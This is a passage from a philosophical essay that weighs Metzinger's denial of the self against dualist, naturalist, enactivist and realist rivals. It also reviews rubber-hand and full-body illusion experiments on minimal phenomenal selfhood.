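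Hasker's reason for believing in an immaterial self at all is the unity of consciousness. A woman in a park sees an oak, hears a dog bark and feels the wind on her face, and these belong to a single experience. Hasker (2013), in *The Dialectic of Soul and Body*, asks what it is that has this experience. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Something is aware of the oak, the bark and the wind together.
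2. No single neuron or particle is aware of all three.
3. A complex state of consciousness can't exist divided among the parts of a physical object.
4. So whatever is aware of the whole is not a physical object made of parts.

The argument depends on the third step. Many wholes do things that none of their parts can do. Twenty people can surround a house, for example, though no single person can. Hasker could reply that surrounding a house is just each person standing in the right place, whereas hearing the bark while seeing the oak is more than one thing hearing and another seeing. He would be right, and this counts against any theory on which neurons have small experiences that add up to a large one.

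But a materialist doesn't have to believe that neurons experience anything. Metzinger can say that the organism is aware of the whole scene because its brain has integrated information about the oak, the bark and the wind into one model. The content of a model can be unified even if the neural activity that carries it is spread across the brain, just as a map of one town can be printed on several sheets. This doesn't explain why the organism is conscious, but neither does Hasker's claim that the soul has the power to be conscious as part of its nature.

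A soul may not explain the unity of consciousness either. Nida-Rümelin also argues from this unity to a simple subject, which Balog compares to a pincushion with experiences stuck in it. Being in the same cushion doesn't connect two pins to each other. The woman has to experience the oak and the bark *together*, and Balog thinks that once she does, positing a simple subject explains nothing further. Hasker might answer that experiencing them together just means that one thing is aware of both. A reductionist can accept this too, since the two sides disagree about whether that one thing could have parts.

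Split-brain patients complicate the view that an indivisible self unifies experience. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. Parfit (1987), in *Divided minds and the nature of persons*, took experiments with these patients to show that one human being can have two separate streams of consciousness. That reading of the experiments is disputed, but the possibility is enough for his argument. If surgeons could separate and reconnect the halves at will, simple selves would have to begin and cease to exist each time. Hasker is better placed than Swinburne to respond, because he could say that a divided brain generates two souls. But then the number of souls would depend on the connections in the brain, and it would be natural to conclude that those connections are what unify experience.

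It is also unclear how a brain could make a soul. Hasker has compared the soul to a magnet's field. *Critique of Emergent Dualism* (Dilley, 2003) quotes his admission that magnetic fields aren't emergent in the strong sense and don't seem to have the unity a mind needs. Stewart Goetz, a fellow dualist who replied to Hasker's 2013 lecture, found it odd that matter could create something out of nothing. Hasker suggests, only as a possibility, that the organism transfers energy to the new soul.

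The soul, as Hasker describes it, has most of the features Metzinger attacks. It is indivisible, and it makes free choices that no earlier physical events determine. It is less independent than Swinburne's soul, because it normally needs a working brain, though Hasker thinks God could sustain it after death. Hasker also leaves out the most mysterious part of Swinburne's account, a "thisness" that makes each soul the one it is, regardless of its qualities or history. For Hasker, a soul is the one it is because it came from a particular brain at a particular time.

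### A self with a body but no parts

In *Non-Cartesian Substance Dualism*, the British metaphysician E. J. Lowe (2012) treats the self as a substance but not a soul. He describes a human person as a psychological substance, a thing that has mental states, and denies that this thing is a living organism. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Lowe holds that selves are distinct from their bodies and from every part of their bodies, but does not claim that selves could exist without them.

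A bronze statue helps explain this. The statue isn't the same thing as its lump of bronze, because only the lump would survive melting. But the statue can't exist apart from the bronze, and it weighs the same. Lowe thinks a self can have a weight and a shape in a similar way.

In one argument, he points out that I could have the same thoughts without my left foot, and presumably without any particular neuron. He concludes that neither my body nor any part of it is the thing that has all and only my thoughts. But a car could also run without its radio, and that doesn't show that something other than the whole car is running. Likewise, my body may be what thinks even if it could still think after losing a foot.

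Lowe (2009), in *Substance and Selfhood*, adds that the self has no parts, unlike the statue in the comparison, which has a head and a base. *Lowe's Non-Cartesian Dualism (2022)* argues that this claim faces serious objections. When I sit in a chair, it is natural to say that one part of me touches the back and another the seat. Lowe could say that I have a size and a weight only derivatively, because my body has them. But if the self has no physical properties in its own right, it seems very much like the soul that Lowe wanted to avoid.

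Lowe keeps the idea that the self is indivisible and says it has a power to choose. In *To Choose or Not to Choose*, Hannan (2010) reports that he regards this power as non-causal, but she doubts that this frees him from explaining how a self could affect its body. Lowe gives up the claim that the self is a substance in Metzinger's strict sense, so Metzinger can't refute him by arguing that nothing is a substance in that sense. Metzinger can still appeal to parsimony, because Lowe counts a self and its body as two things where a materialist counts one.

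### Ganeri's self without a substance

Jonardon Ganeri, a philosopher who works on both Indian and Western theories of mind, thinks that selves are real and entirely natural. In his blog post *Participation*, he describes a self as a unity of "immersion, participation, and coordination". Suppose the nurse realises with shame that she has forgotten a patient's medicine. She is immersed in the shame because she feels it from the inside. She participates in it when she treats it as her own and accepts the obligations that come with it, such as owning up and going back to the ward. Unconscious processes coordinate what she feels with what she is committed to. If her shame had no bearing on what she thought she ought to do, something would be missing from her selfhood.

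Ganeri's book *The self* defends a "liberal" naturalism, which allows reasons and obligations to be part of nature. It also examines the idea that emergence is a kind of transformation, in which ingredients gain new powers by combining. Ancient Indian materialists compared consciousness to the power to intoxicate, which grain acquires when it ferments. Chemists can now explain that power, so by Hasker's test it is only weakly emergent. A defender of strong emergence would need a better example, but Ganeri's account of the self doesn't obviously need strong emergence, since it doesn't claim that a new substance emerges.

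Ganeri denies that anything without a body could be a self. He therefore gives up substantiality, and his account does not require an unchanging core. He keeps a kind of unity and a kind of agency, but the agency consists in answering to reasons and involves no power beyond the organism's own processes. He complains that Buddhists who deny the self assume too readily what a self would have to be, and he could make the same complaint about Metzinger.

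Metzinger's and Ganeri's views are closer than they sound. Metzinger accepts that there are persons, and Ganeri's self is much like a person in Metzinger's sense, described from the first-person point of view. To reject Ganeri's self, Metzinger would have to deny either that anyone is related to her own feelings and commitments in the way Ganeri describes, which seems plainly false, or that "self" is a good name for it.

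### Living systems that keep themselves going

The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela looked for selves in organisms as simple as bacteria. A bacterium uses food to build its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemical reactions that build it. The cell thus makes its own boundary, and has to keep making it to stay alive. This need also gives the cell's surroundings a meaning they wouldn't otherwise have. Sugar is just a molecule until something needs it, and a bacterium that swims towards sugar is already treating some places as better than others. Varela and his followers call this sense-making, and say the organism "enacts" its world.

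The philosopher Evan Thompson, who worked with Varela, extended this approach to human selves. He compares the self to a dance, which exists only while someone is dancing. Matthew MacKenzie combines the approach with Buddhist philosophy. He agrees with the Buddhists that there is no inner substance, but he thinks a self emerges as a living system repeatedly takes experiences, memories and a body to be its own. Neither philosopher regards the self as an illusion.

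A self of this kind has none of the three features that Metzinger lists. It can't exist without the materials it constantly replaces, it has no fixed core, and it can be divided. Bacteria reproduce by splitting in two, much as Tubby does, and biologists don't look for a hidden fact about which half is the original. Enactive theorists use "autonomy" to mean that the system maintains itself, which it can do without any power beyond the processes that make it up.

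All this is very close to Metzinger's statement that we are processes and not things. In a 2004 lecture in Varela's honour, Metzinger quoted Varela as saying that his lifelong question was why "emergent selves, virtual identities" turn up all over the place. Metzinger then said that he too worked on self-consciousness, but thought that no selves exist. If Varela's selves are only virtual identities, the two men may have differed more in their wording than in what they thought existed.

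Metzinger and Varela did disagree about how the process works. In an interview, Metzinger recalls Varela telling him that his story was right in principle but that his "representationalism" made it all false. Varela thought that minds arise from what an organism does in its surroundings, and he didn't want to explain them by models inside the brain. Metzinger replied that enacting is a relation in which some A enacts some B, and he asked whether anyone could say "in a non-circular way" what A and B are. If a self enacts itself, it seems that it must already exist to do so.

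In the case of the bacterium, A is a set of chemical reactions and B is a membrane. Although each keeps the other going, the explanation isn't circular, because a chemist can describe both without mentioning a self. In the human case, A would be a living body with a nervous system, and B would be the pattern of taking certain experiences to be one's own. Metzinger already believes in both. But he would still want to know how a body takes an experience to be its own, since a bacterium maintains a boundary and presumably has no sense of being someone. An enactive theorist has to add something to self-maintenance to explain that sense, and it is hard to say what without bringing back some form of self-representation.

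## The view that the self is what the self-model represents

If people feel like someone because they represent themselves, there ought to be something that they represent. Some philosophers accept most of what Metzinger says about the self-model and conclude from it that selves exist. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism's self-model guides it successfully.
2. When a model reliably guides an organism, this is usually because it represents something real.
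3. So the self-model probably represents something real.
4. The self is whatever the self-model represents.
5. So selves probably exist, though people may be wrong about what they are like.

The first two steps are plausible, since a model of a fictional body would hardly get the nurse across her ward.

However, a useful model can represent something that doesn't exist. Sailors have long navigated as if the stars were fixed to a huge sphere turning around the Earth. This works because the stars appear in the predicted directions, even though there is no sphere. People who thought whales were fish, by contrast, were wrong about something that does exist. Realists think the self is like the whale, a real thing that people misdescribe, while Metzinger thinks it is like the sphere and doesn't exist.

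A realist has to say what the nurse is wrong about when she badly misjudges herself. Suppose she thinks she is generous, though she hardly ever helps a colleague. Suppose she also feels so much larger than she is that she turns sideways in doorways she could walk straight through.

### The living animal

The simplest answer, which Kenneth Taylor defends in *Selfhood as Self-Representation*, is that she is wrong about a living human animal. He thinks self-representations are special because of how they represent, not because they represent a special inner object. The nurse and her colleagues can all think about her, but only she can do so through a self-representation.

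For Taylor, such representations connect the nurse's present thoughts and feelings with each other and with past and future ones, and distinguish her from other people. He calls the capacity to use them "selfhood". A self is just an animal (or possibly an artefact) that has this capacity. If the nurse lost it permanently, the animal might live on but would no longer be a self.

Taylor expects followers of Descartes to object that he assumes self-representations without first supplying a self to do the representing. But the animal can do the representing, and it exists before it has the capacity to represent itself. Taylor thinks only further mental capacities underlie this one, and that they don't amount to a Cartesian ego.

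This view can easily explain the nurse's mistakes about herself, because the self is an animal whose width anyone can measure and whose habits her colleagues can observe. Metzinger would object that an animal has parts, changes and can't exist alone, but Taylor thinks such standards for a self are too high. He gives the same reply to philosophers who would accept a self only if the brain had a central executive, though he agrees that it doesn't have one. "If self-representing human animals are robustly real, then so too are selves", he writes. That is hard to deny given his definition of a self, and Metzinger accepts that such animals exist.

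Marcello Ghin defines a similar self using Metzinger's own concepts. He starts with a physical system that organises and sustains itself, as a bacterium does, and adds a conscious self-model, which a bacterium presumably lacks. On this definition the nurse is a self, though not a substance. Hohwy and Michael, in *Why should any body have a self?*, quote Metzinger describing a self in this weak sense as a "self-sustaining physical system that can represent itself". According to them, he denies only a stronger self, on the ground that the self-model is a mere process. That is no objection to Ghin, who identifies the self with the whole system, not its model.

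### The hidden causes of behaviour

Hohwy and Michael propose a less obvious candidate. They start with a brain estimating where a light flashed. Suppose the light is at 0, and two noisy samples put it at −1 and 1. An estimate of 0 misses each sample by 1, for a total error of 2, while an estimate of −3 misses them by 2 and 4, for a total of 6. The brain never observes the true location, but it can get close to it by keeping such errors low in the long run.

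If the light then starts to disappear every few seconds, the brain has to infer another cause. Someone may be waving a hand in front of the light, or the perceiver may be blinking. To predict its input, the brain therefore has to model its own body and whatever moves that body. Suppose the nurse usually likes company but keeps leaving parties early. She may be turning into an introvert, or she may be depressed, or the parties may have got worse. As evidence comes in, her brain builds a model of the traits, moods, beliefs and desires behind what she does. Hohwy and Michael identify the self with these hidden internal causes.

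This gives Hohwy and Michael a reply to Hume, who found only fleeting perceptions when he looked for himself. They write that he might as well have complained that he never perceives seasons, only snowfall and falling leaves, and they call his mistake the "short-timescale fallacy". The reply works against anyone who expects to find a self by looking inwards for a minute. But Hohwy and Michael waver about what Hume missed, since they identify the self with a set of causes and later describe it as a useful abstraction for recognising long-term patterns among those causes. The causes could make the nurse leave a party, but an abstraction, like the average temperature for March, can't make anything happen.

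On this account, the self-model is also part of the self, because what people believe about themselves affects what they do. The model is therefore partly a model of itself, which raises the question of what could keep it accurate. Hohwy and Michael answer that action tests it. For example, a woman who thinks she dislikes atonal music might notice that she has been to a lot of Schönberg concerts. She could revise her opinion of herself, or she could move somewhere without such concerts, but to move for that reason she would have to recognise her own tendency to attend them.

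People also change to fit their self-models. From about eighteen months, a child who sees an adult try and fail to close a drawer tends to copy what the adult was trying to do. Hohwy and Michael think children interpret adults as agents with goals and then make themselves more like the agents they take adults to be. This makes their models of agents truer of themselves. The same thing can happen in adults. In one split-brain experiment, researchers showed a woman's right hemisphere an instruction to leave the room. When they asked her left hemisphere what she was doing, she made up the explanation that she was getting a soda, and then she went and got one.

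This view fits the nurse's mistake about her character. Her opinion that she is generous implies predictions about her behaviour, and her colleagues can point out that these keep failing. If she began helping people in order to live up to her opinion, it could become true without her revising it. Her mistake about her size is a little different because Hohwy and Michael reserve the word "self" for causes deeper than the body, so strictly speaking she is wrong about her body rather than her self. But they think that body and self belong to one causal network, and her false belief about her size is one of the causes that make her turn sideways.

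It is less clear where this self ends. A liver disease might also make the nurse leave parties early. It would be hidden and internal, and it would predict her behaviour well, but few people would call it part of her self. Hohwy and Michael could restrict the self to psychological causes, and most of their examples are psychological. However, the restriction doesn't come from their theory of prediction, since modelling the disease would improve a brain's predictions just as modelling introversion would. It seems to come from the everyday idea of a person's character, which they set out to explain.

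### Baker's persons

In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, Lynne Rudder Baker starts with a capacity that she thinks only a person could have, rather than with the question of what a self-model represents.

A dog sees the world from a point of view but doesn't think of itself *as* having one, as a person can. A person can think "I am registered to vote" and also "I believe that I* am registered to vote". The star marks a thought in which someone attributes a first-person thought to herself, without picking herself out by a name or a description. The man who mistook his reflection in a shop window for a shabby stranger could have thought "I believe that he is shabby" about himself, but he couldn't think "I believe that I* am shabby" until he recognized himself.

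Baker defines persons by this capacity. She thinks the nurse would stop existing if the nurse lost it irretrievably, even if her body went on breathing. In her view, a person's body constitutes her, as a piece of marble constitutes a statue, but she isn't identical with it, since it could outlast her. She isn't a soul either. Baker accepts that the capacity evolved and that something in the brain makes it possible, but she denies that any third-person description could replace it.

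Metzinger's description of "I am certain that I* exist" is roughly that the speaker has a conscious self-model, part of which represents the rest of it, and that she experiences this relation as certainty. Baker objects that when she utters the sentence, it is about Lynne Baker, whereas the description applies to anybody, and that neither the sentence nor the description entails the other. Even if neuroscientists found the self-model in the brain, she argues, they would at most have discovered when people have such thoughts, and would not have eliminated the thoughts.

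Baker is right that something gets lost, since she could hear a recording of the sentence, accept everything Metzinger says about its speaker and still not realise that she was the speaker. But losing a way of thinking doesn't have to mean that an entity has been left out. An arrow marked "you are here" adds information that no list of streets can give, yet it points to a place already on the map. Baker herself insists that "I" refers to the same person whom other people call Lynne Baker. To show that persons belong among the things that exist, she needs her further claim that the capacity is essential to whoever has it. Metzinger can reply that organisms gain and lose the capacity, and that an organism which loses it loses its self-model but continues to exist.

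Baker's best argument concerns what "I" refers to. In 2003 Metzinger wrote that in thoughts like "I believe that I* am in Austria", the thinker is the whole system, while "I*" is the content of the transparent self-model. The believer would then be an organism, but the thing in Austria would be the content of a model, and it is hard to see how such content could be in Austria. Baker finds it absurd that "I" should change its reference in the middle of a thought, and asks which of the two she is supposed to be.

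Metzinger (2006) probably gives his answer in *Reply to Gallagher*, though he wasn't writing about Baker. He says the self-model's content is only the means by which people refer to themselves, and "I" refers to "the system as a whole", including even the person's history and social context. Both uses of "I" then refer to the organism, which really is in Austria.

That removes the equivocation, but only if Metzinger gives up his 2003 claim that thinking about oneself is always reference *to* the content of the self-model. It also brings his view very close to Taylor's. If "I" always refers to a real organism, then the nurse's thoughts about herself are about that organism, and the remaining question is whether it should be called a self.

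The same answer resolves Baker's other worries. She imagines a scientist using an electron microscope who thinks, "I can hardly believe that I'm looking at electrons." Baker says that if Metzinger is right, the scientist cannot think clearly about what she is doing. But the scientist can know that she is looking at electrons without knowing how her brain represents her. Baker also imagines a soldier having his leg amputated on a battlefield, and asks why we should relieve his pain if no real subject has it. Metzinger told her in an email that subjects without selves can suffer, and that their suffering is real. That seems right, but here too he has to give up the claim that nobody is there.

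### Selves that exist only as represented

Dennett thinks that selves are real in much the same way as centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity isn't one of its parts, but it helps to predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett calls a self a "centre of narrative gravity", an abstraction that depends on all the interpretations, by the person and by others, that make up the biography of a living body.

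According to Ismael, in *Saving the Baby*, Dennett believes that nothing inside the mind corresponds to this self. Many separate subsystems produce a person's behaviour without supervision, much as a termite colony looks purposeful although each termite only follows its own routine. Ismael responds by examining systems that steer by an internal model of themselves and their surroundings. A ship's crew that plots the ship's position on a chart and sets a course from it isn't much like a termite colony. This is a good reason to think that self-models help guide behaviour. Metzinger would agree, but would still deny that what a self-model represents is a self.

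Hohwy and Michael object to Dennett that a story can't be wrong about the character it creates, whereas the nurse can be wrong about being generous. This is a little unfair to him. People can miscalculate a centre of gravity, and the nurse's biography includes what her colleagues think of her, so their version can correct hers. The objection is stronger if everyone on the ward shares her flattering opinion. Dennett would then have to say that what she does counts for more than any story about it, which is close to Hohwy and Michael's own view. They also point out that small children lack the language to tell stories, and that many lives don't make a coherent story.

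Bayne's "merely intentional" self is the centre of a person's experience, not of her life story. The nurse's case is awkward for this view. Hercule Poirot is Belgian because Agatha Christie made him so, and there is no real Poirot for her to be wrong about. Likewise, if the nurse's self exists only as she represents it, and she represents it as large and generous, then it seems to be large and generous. Bayne could answer that the centre of her experience has no size or character, and that only the woman having the experience does. But then "I am generous" is false of the woman, and the virtual self has hardly any features the nurse could be right or wrong about. Schmidt, who calls the view "virtual phenomenalism", argues that its advantages depend on assuming that a self consists in self-experience, an assumption that would bring Bayne's view much closer to Zahavi's.

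The philosopher Philip Gerrans reads Metzinger himself as a kind of realist about the self. On his reading, the self is an avatar, like the figure a player steers through a video game. The brain constructs it to control the body. The avatar is a way of experiencing the body's dealings with the world, and Gerrans thinks this is all the selfhood anyone needs. It isn't an object in the world, as a body or a brain state is. It isn't an illusion either, because an illusion is a perception that gets its object wrong, and nobody perceives the avatar in that way.

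The nurse's oversized avatar is a bad one because it makes her turn sideways for no reason. Its difference from her isn't itself a mistake, since an avatar doesn't have to look like the player. This is an attractive account of bodily feelings, which may be useful without being accurate. But the turning is pointless because her actual hips would fit through the actual doorway, so Gerrans still needs a real body for the avatar to fit well or badly.

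### How wrong a self-model can be

Gerrans has also argued, with Chris Letheby, that no self exists. They think the self-model represents something much like Descartes's self, an indivisible thing that stays the same over time and is distinct from its experiences. Nothing in the organism fits that description. In *Symposium on Letheby and Gerrans, “Self unbound”*, Michael asks whether their view makes it impossible to think about the self while being wrong about it. He and Hohwy hold that a self-model refers to the internal causes it has interacted with and helped to shape, however badly it describes them. He admits that this may make it too easy for a self-model to refer, since it is hard to see how one could ever fail to.

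Letheby and Gerrans reply that something causes people to have thoughts about gods, but Hohwy and Michael wouldn't call those causes God. When a description is far enough from the facts, they argue, the right response is "elimination rather than revision".

The size of the gap depends partly on what the self-model represents, and there is little evidence about that. Michael mentions experiments in which people prioritized information about themselves, and did much the same with information about friends and family and even with arbitrary shapes they had learned to associate with the word "you". He takes this to suggest a self without sharp boundaries. Letheby and Gerrans answer that a model of a sharply bounded thing would also have to represent its relations to other things, just as a good model of a dining table includes its sentimental value. To support their own view, they cite people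 who felt they were dying or dissolving while on psychedelic drugs, which would be odd if their brains had only ever represented a bundle. Raphaël Millière objects that people may *believe* they are lasting substances without experiencing themselves that way, and that this belief varies between cultures.

Even if Letheby and Gerrans are right about the content, their comparison with gods is too harsh. Whatever causes thoughts about a thunder god probably does very little of what the god was supposed to do, but the organism does most of what people expect of a self. It has the nurse's experiences, does what she does, remembers her childhood and is what she refers to when she says "I". It isn't simple or unchanging, so someone who thinks a self must have those features will still say that there is no self. But it would be strange to conclude that her thoughts about herself have been about nothing.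 Letheby and Gerrans partly concede this when they call their basic point compatible with agnosticism about whether "what remains truly qualifies as a self".

Perhaps no particular amount of error stops a self-model from representing something. The nurse could be wrong about her height, her age and her courage as well, and these would still be mistakes about her, because her self-model takes its input from her body and controls her legs. Accuracy alone doesn't make a model represent someone, either. If a painter invents a face that happens to match a stranger's exactly, he hasn't painted a portrait of that stranger.

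A model can also lose its connection to one part of its object and keep the rest. Ramachandran's patient felt an arm that wasn't there, so that part of his self-model had no object, but the model as a whole still represented his body. In his reply to Gallagher, Metzinger considers the much more extreme case of a brain in a vat, and says that almost everything in its self-model would be misrepresentation. He wonders whether such a brain would still be a representational system at all, since its self-model no longer helps to explain any intelligent behaviour. He leaves the question open and calls the brain "weakly representational" for the time being. Baker thinks that most of our thoughts depend on the world around us. Nobody could dread tomorrow's search committee, she says, in a world without search committees. If she is right, a brain that had always been in a vat would be wrong about much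 less than Metzinger supposes, because it couldn't have most of the thoughts he thinks would be false.

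## What bodily illusions show about the experience of selfhood

Since 1998, psychologists have learned to give healthy people illusions like the phantom-limb patient's, first about a hand and then about where their whole body is. Metzinger helped design one of these experiments. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the brain constructs the ordinary feeling of being inside one's own body. But they support his denial of selves only if an experience that the brain constructs can't also be an experience of something real.

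### A rubber hand

In the first rubber hand experiment, ten people each sat with their left arm hidden behind a screen and looked at a life-sized rubber left hand on the table in front of them. The experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two small paintbrushes, keeping the strokes in time. Afterwards, people reported feeling the touch of the brush they could see, as if the rubber hand had sensed it. When describing the experience in their own words, eight of the ten spoke of the rubber hand as theirs.

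A second experiment measured where people felt their left hand was. With their eyes shut, they slid their right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with their left index finger. After a long period of stroking in time, their reaches had shifted by an average of 23 millimetres towards the rubber hand. In a control group, where the two brushes moved slightly out of time, reaches had shifted 13 millimetres the other way. The first group said they had felt the illusion for 42 per cent of the period, and the control group for 7 per cent.

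These changes are modest. Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke, in *Multisensory Perception and Bodily Self-Consciousness*, note that the felt hand usually moves only a few centimetres, much less than the distance to the fake one, and that the feeling of owning the fake hand is often weak even after half an hour. The two effects can also occur separately, so an error in pointing doesn't show that someone feels the rubber hand is hers. People also still felt like someone throughout, because feeling that a strange hand was *theirs* assumes that there was somebody for it to belong to.

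### A whole body

In 2007 two groups tried the same illusion on the whole body. Both filmed people from behind and showed them the live video in goggles, so that they saw their own backs.

In *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences*, Ehrsson (2007) put his cameras two metres behind the person's chair. He touched the person's chest with one rod, out of view, while moving a second rod towards a spot just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting there would be. After two minutes, 18 people tended to agree that they were sitting behind their own bodies, and one said, "I was sitting over there, behind myself." The same people then rated this experience on a scale from −3 to +3, averaging +2.1 when the two rods moved together and +0.5 when they alternated. In both conditions, people denied having felt themselves float from their bodies to the cameras.

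Ehrsson told another 12 people that nobody would hit them, then swung a hammer at the spot below the cameras. Their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so with fear, went up more when the rods had moved together, and they rated their anxiety higher, at 4.3 out of 10 against 2.6. They might have learned to expect a touch whenever they saw something move, so Ehrsson tested 11 more people. In the control condition, he touched their real shoulder in full view, which also matched sight with touch. The hammer still produced a bigger response after the illusion.

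In *Video ergo sum* (2007), Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues, including Metzinger, stroked people's backs and showed them the stroking on a virtual body in front of them. When participants saw and felt the strokes at the same time, they felt as if the virtual body were their own. The experimenters then blindfolded them, moved them and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing. Participants ended up too close to where they had seen the virtual body.

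Pomés and Slater (2013), in *Drift and ownership toward a distant virtual body*, report the objection that people in this set-up merely recognise themselves. I can point at a photograph and say "that's me" without feeling that I own the photograph. But Martinez-Conde, in *The Lab Route to Out-of-Body Experiences*, reports that people also drifted towards a fake body that wasn't an image of them, though not towards an upright block. The drift towards the fake body makes simple recognition a less likely explanation, and the lack of drift towards the block shows that people weren't just overshooting whenever they walked.

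The drift is not very robust. *Visual capture and the experience of having two bodies* describes a later version of the experiment in which people saw two virtual bodies. The drift towards the bodies was 11.7 centimetres when the stroking matched and 1.3 centimetres when it didn't, but a second study in the same article found no significant effect.

Ehrsson's participants felt that they were behind their real bodies, while participants in the other 2007 experiment felt that they were in front of theirs. Lenggenhager, Mouthon and Blanke (2009), in *Spatial aspects of bodily self-consciousness*, thought that people might be locating themselves wherever they *saw* the touch. To test this, they laid 21 men face down on a table a metre high, with a camera two metres above them, so that each man seemed to look down on his own back. If they were right, he should feel lower when touched on the back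 and higher when touched on the chest.

Each man imagined dropping a ball and pressed a button when he let go and again when it hit the floor. When he felt strokes on his back and saw them at the same moment, the ball took 736 milliseconds to land, against 833 when he saw them late. So the men did seem to feel closer to the floor. It is impossible to say how much closer, because a real ball falls from a height *h* in

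t = √(2h/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That comes to about 450 milliseconds for a metre, so the imagined balls fell much too slowly for anyone to turn the times into distances. Stroking the chest in time made no reliable difference compared with stroking it out of time, so the evidence that people can feel raised is weaker. The men were no more inclined to say that they had two bodies in any of the conditions.

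### Whether people feel what they expect to feel

This evidence depends heavily on what people say they feel, and they may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear. Ehrsson's questionnaire included seven statements unrelated to the illusion, and people generally didn't agree with them. That suggests they weren't simply agreeing with everything, but they could still have guessed which answers the experimenter wanted. If two rods touch you at the same moment and you are asked whether you felt you were behind yourself, you can easily guess that the experimenter hopes you will say yes.

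Stroking people out of time doesn't fully solve this problem, because they can guess that the experimenter expects a weaker effect. Ehrsson's 18 participants had just been through the illusion and filled in a questionnaire about it when they compared the two conditions. Ehrsson also knew which condition he was running when he swung the hammer, though he tried to swing it the same way each time.

In 2020 the psychologist Peter Lush and his colleagues reported that people who respond strongly to hypnotic suggestion also tend to report a stronger rubber hand illusion. They proposed that some participants unintentionally produce the experience they think is expected. Defenders of the usual explanation replied that suggestible people also give higher ratings when the strokes are out of sync, so suggestibility doesn't explain the difference between synchronous and asynchronous stroking. Lush's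 side answered that people expect such a difference, and that this expectation could be enough to produce it.

The skin responses don't settle the dispute, since someone who vividly imagines a hammer coming at her may well sweat. But the dispute bears more on how the illusion works than on whether selves exist. If Lush is right, matching sight with touch explains less than the experimenters thought, and people's expectations explain more. A brain could still produce the feeling of owning a hand without the hand. Metzinger already treats the self-model as a hypothesis, and there is no reason expectations shouldn't affect a hypothesis.

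### The simplest experience of being someone

Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, argue that experiments on hands can't reveal what the experience of being someone basically consists of. After certain kinds of brain damage, some people insist that their left hand belongs to a doctor or a relative. They are mistaken about one part of their body but still feel like one person with one body. Blanke and Metzinger say that to understand this feeling, researchers have to change how people experience the body as a whole.

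Blanke and Metzinger call the simplest form of the feeling of being a self "minimal phenomenal selfhood" and say it has three ingredients. The person identifies with a whole body, experiences herself as being at a particular place and time, and has a first-person perspective in a weak, purely geometrical sense. This means only that she sees the scene from some point, just as a photograph is taken from some point. She needn't experience herself as *looking* at anything. That would take what Metzinger calls a model of the subject-object relation, which Blanke and Metzinger count as a stronger kind of perspective. Zahavi's experiential self differs from both because he thinks it belongs to every experience, whereas minimal phenomenal selfhood is a particular content that an experience might lack.

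Neurological patients show that these ingredients can separate. In an out-of-body experience, a person typically seems to float above her physical body and look down at it, and she identifies with the floating body. In heautoscopy, a rarer condition, a patient sees a double of himself and may feel that he is in his own body, in the double, or in each in quick succession. Some say they feel split into two selves. People usually feel that they are in the place they see from, but the two places can differ. While doctors were stimulating one patient's brain with electrodes, he still saw the room from where his body was but felt that he was about two metres behind it.

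By this standard, neither 2007 experiment produced an out-of-body experience, despite the title of Ehrsson's paper. Blanke and Metzinger think the participants' state was more like mild heautoscopy. They also acknowledge that neither experiment affected the stronger kind of perspective, since all the participants still experienced themselves as looking at something.

Blanke and Metzinger's most controversial conclusion is that the experience of being someone doesn't require agency, the experience of controlling what one does. Their participants sat or stood still while somebody else touched them, and that was enough to change which body they identified with. Controlling a body may be how children come to feel like someone, but control might cause that experience without being part of it, in which case something else could have caused it instead.

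The illusions are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that people would still feel like someone if they had no sense of being able to do anything. The experiments show that passive touch can change where people feel they are, but Ehrsson's participants kept still because he had asked them to. They could have stood up at any moment, and they were paying attention and forming opinions throughout. Out-of-body experiences come closer to supporting the claim. Sylvan Muldoon, who published detailed descriptions of his own in 1929, wrote that he rose towards the ceiling "horizontal and powerless", though in the same passage he describes managing to turn around.

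It is also unclear whether the illusions changed how people experienced the *whole* body. The philosopher Adrian Alsmith objects that the experimenters could not tell whether someone identified with the entire virtual body or only with the part being stroked. The full-body illusion might be a version of the rubber hand illusion that affects only the back. Metzinger (2013), in *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?*, takes the objection seriously and suggests that there may be no fact of the matter, because the experience itself may not distinguish between the two. That is possible, but the reply is awkward for Metzinger because he had made identification with the body *as a whole* part of his definition.

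### Being a point in space

By then Metzinger had another reason to change the definition. Some people who have had out-of-body experiences say they had no body at all, not even a floating one. In a German survey, 18.8 per cent described the experience as bodiless, 34.4 per cent felt they were in a body like their own, and 21.9 per cent found themselves in a cloud, in fog or at a point in space. Across six studies that the psychologist Carlos Alvarado reviewed, an average of 31 per cent described themselves as "pure consciousness".

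The figures in those six studies ranged from 7 to 80 per cent, so the average doesn't mean much. Metzinger also points out that nobody knows exactly what people meant by their answers. Someone who says she was "pure consciousness" may have felt that she was at a particular spot near the ceiling, looking down. But even a few reliable reports would show that people can feel like someone without identifying with a body.

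Some dreams seem to show the same thing. In one report that Metzinger quotes, the dreamer was thinking about an examination and had an image of an open book, and "nothing else". Metzinger infers that the dreamer experienced being someone who thinks and who sees the book from a certain point. He reads a lot into very few words. The dreamer never mentions being located anywhere, and people describing a dream in the morning will say "I was thinking" whether or not the dream included any sense of being an "I". Jennifer Windt, on whose work Metzinger relies, is more careful, saying that a sense of location in space and time is what minimal selfhood requires, "or at least the retrospective description" of it.

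If the reports are accurate, people don't need to identify with a body to feel like someone, and two of the ingredients merge into one. Metzinger adopts Windt's shorter definition, "transparent self-location in a spatiotemporal frame of reference". On this definition, feeling like someone requires only an experience of being here, now, that one can't recognise as the product of a model. Bellingrath (2024), in *The emergence of subjective temporality*, also treats identification with a whole body as unnecessary, though he allows that minimal selfhood may have no single essence.

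The new definition doesn't obviously capture what it is meant to define. Metzinger himself asks how experiencing "this, here and now" differs from experiencing "I *am* this, here and now". A scene can appear from a particular point without anyone identifying with that point. He also leaves open whether the dreamer must experience herself as a *knower*, someone who directs her own attention and thought. If she must, agency is necessary after all, though mental rather than bodily. He thinks agency probably isn't necessary, since people report feeling like someone even when they neither move nor pursue a train of thought. By 2018, in the interview with him and colleagues, he doubted that anyone could check such things by introspection.

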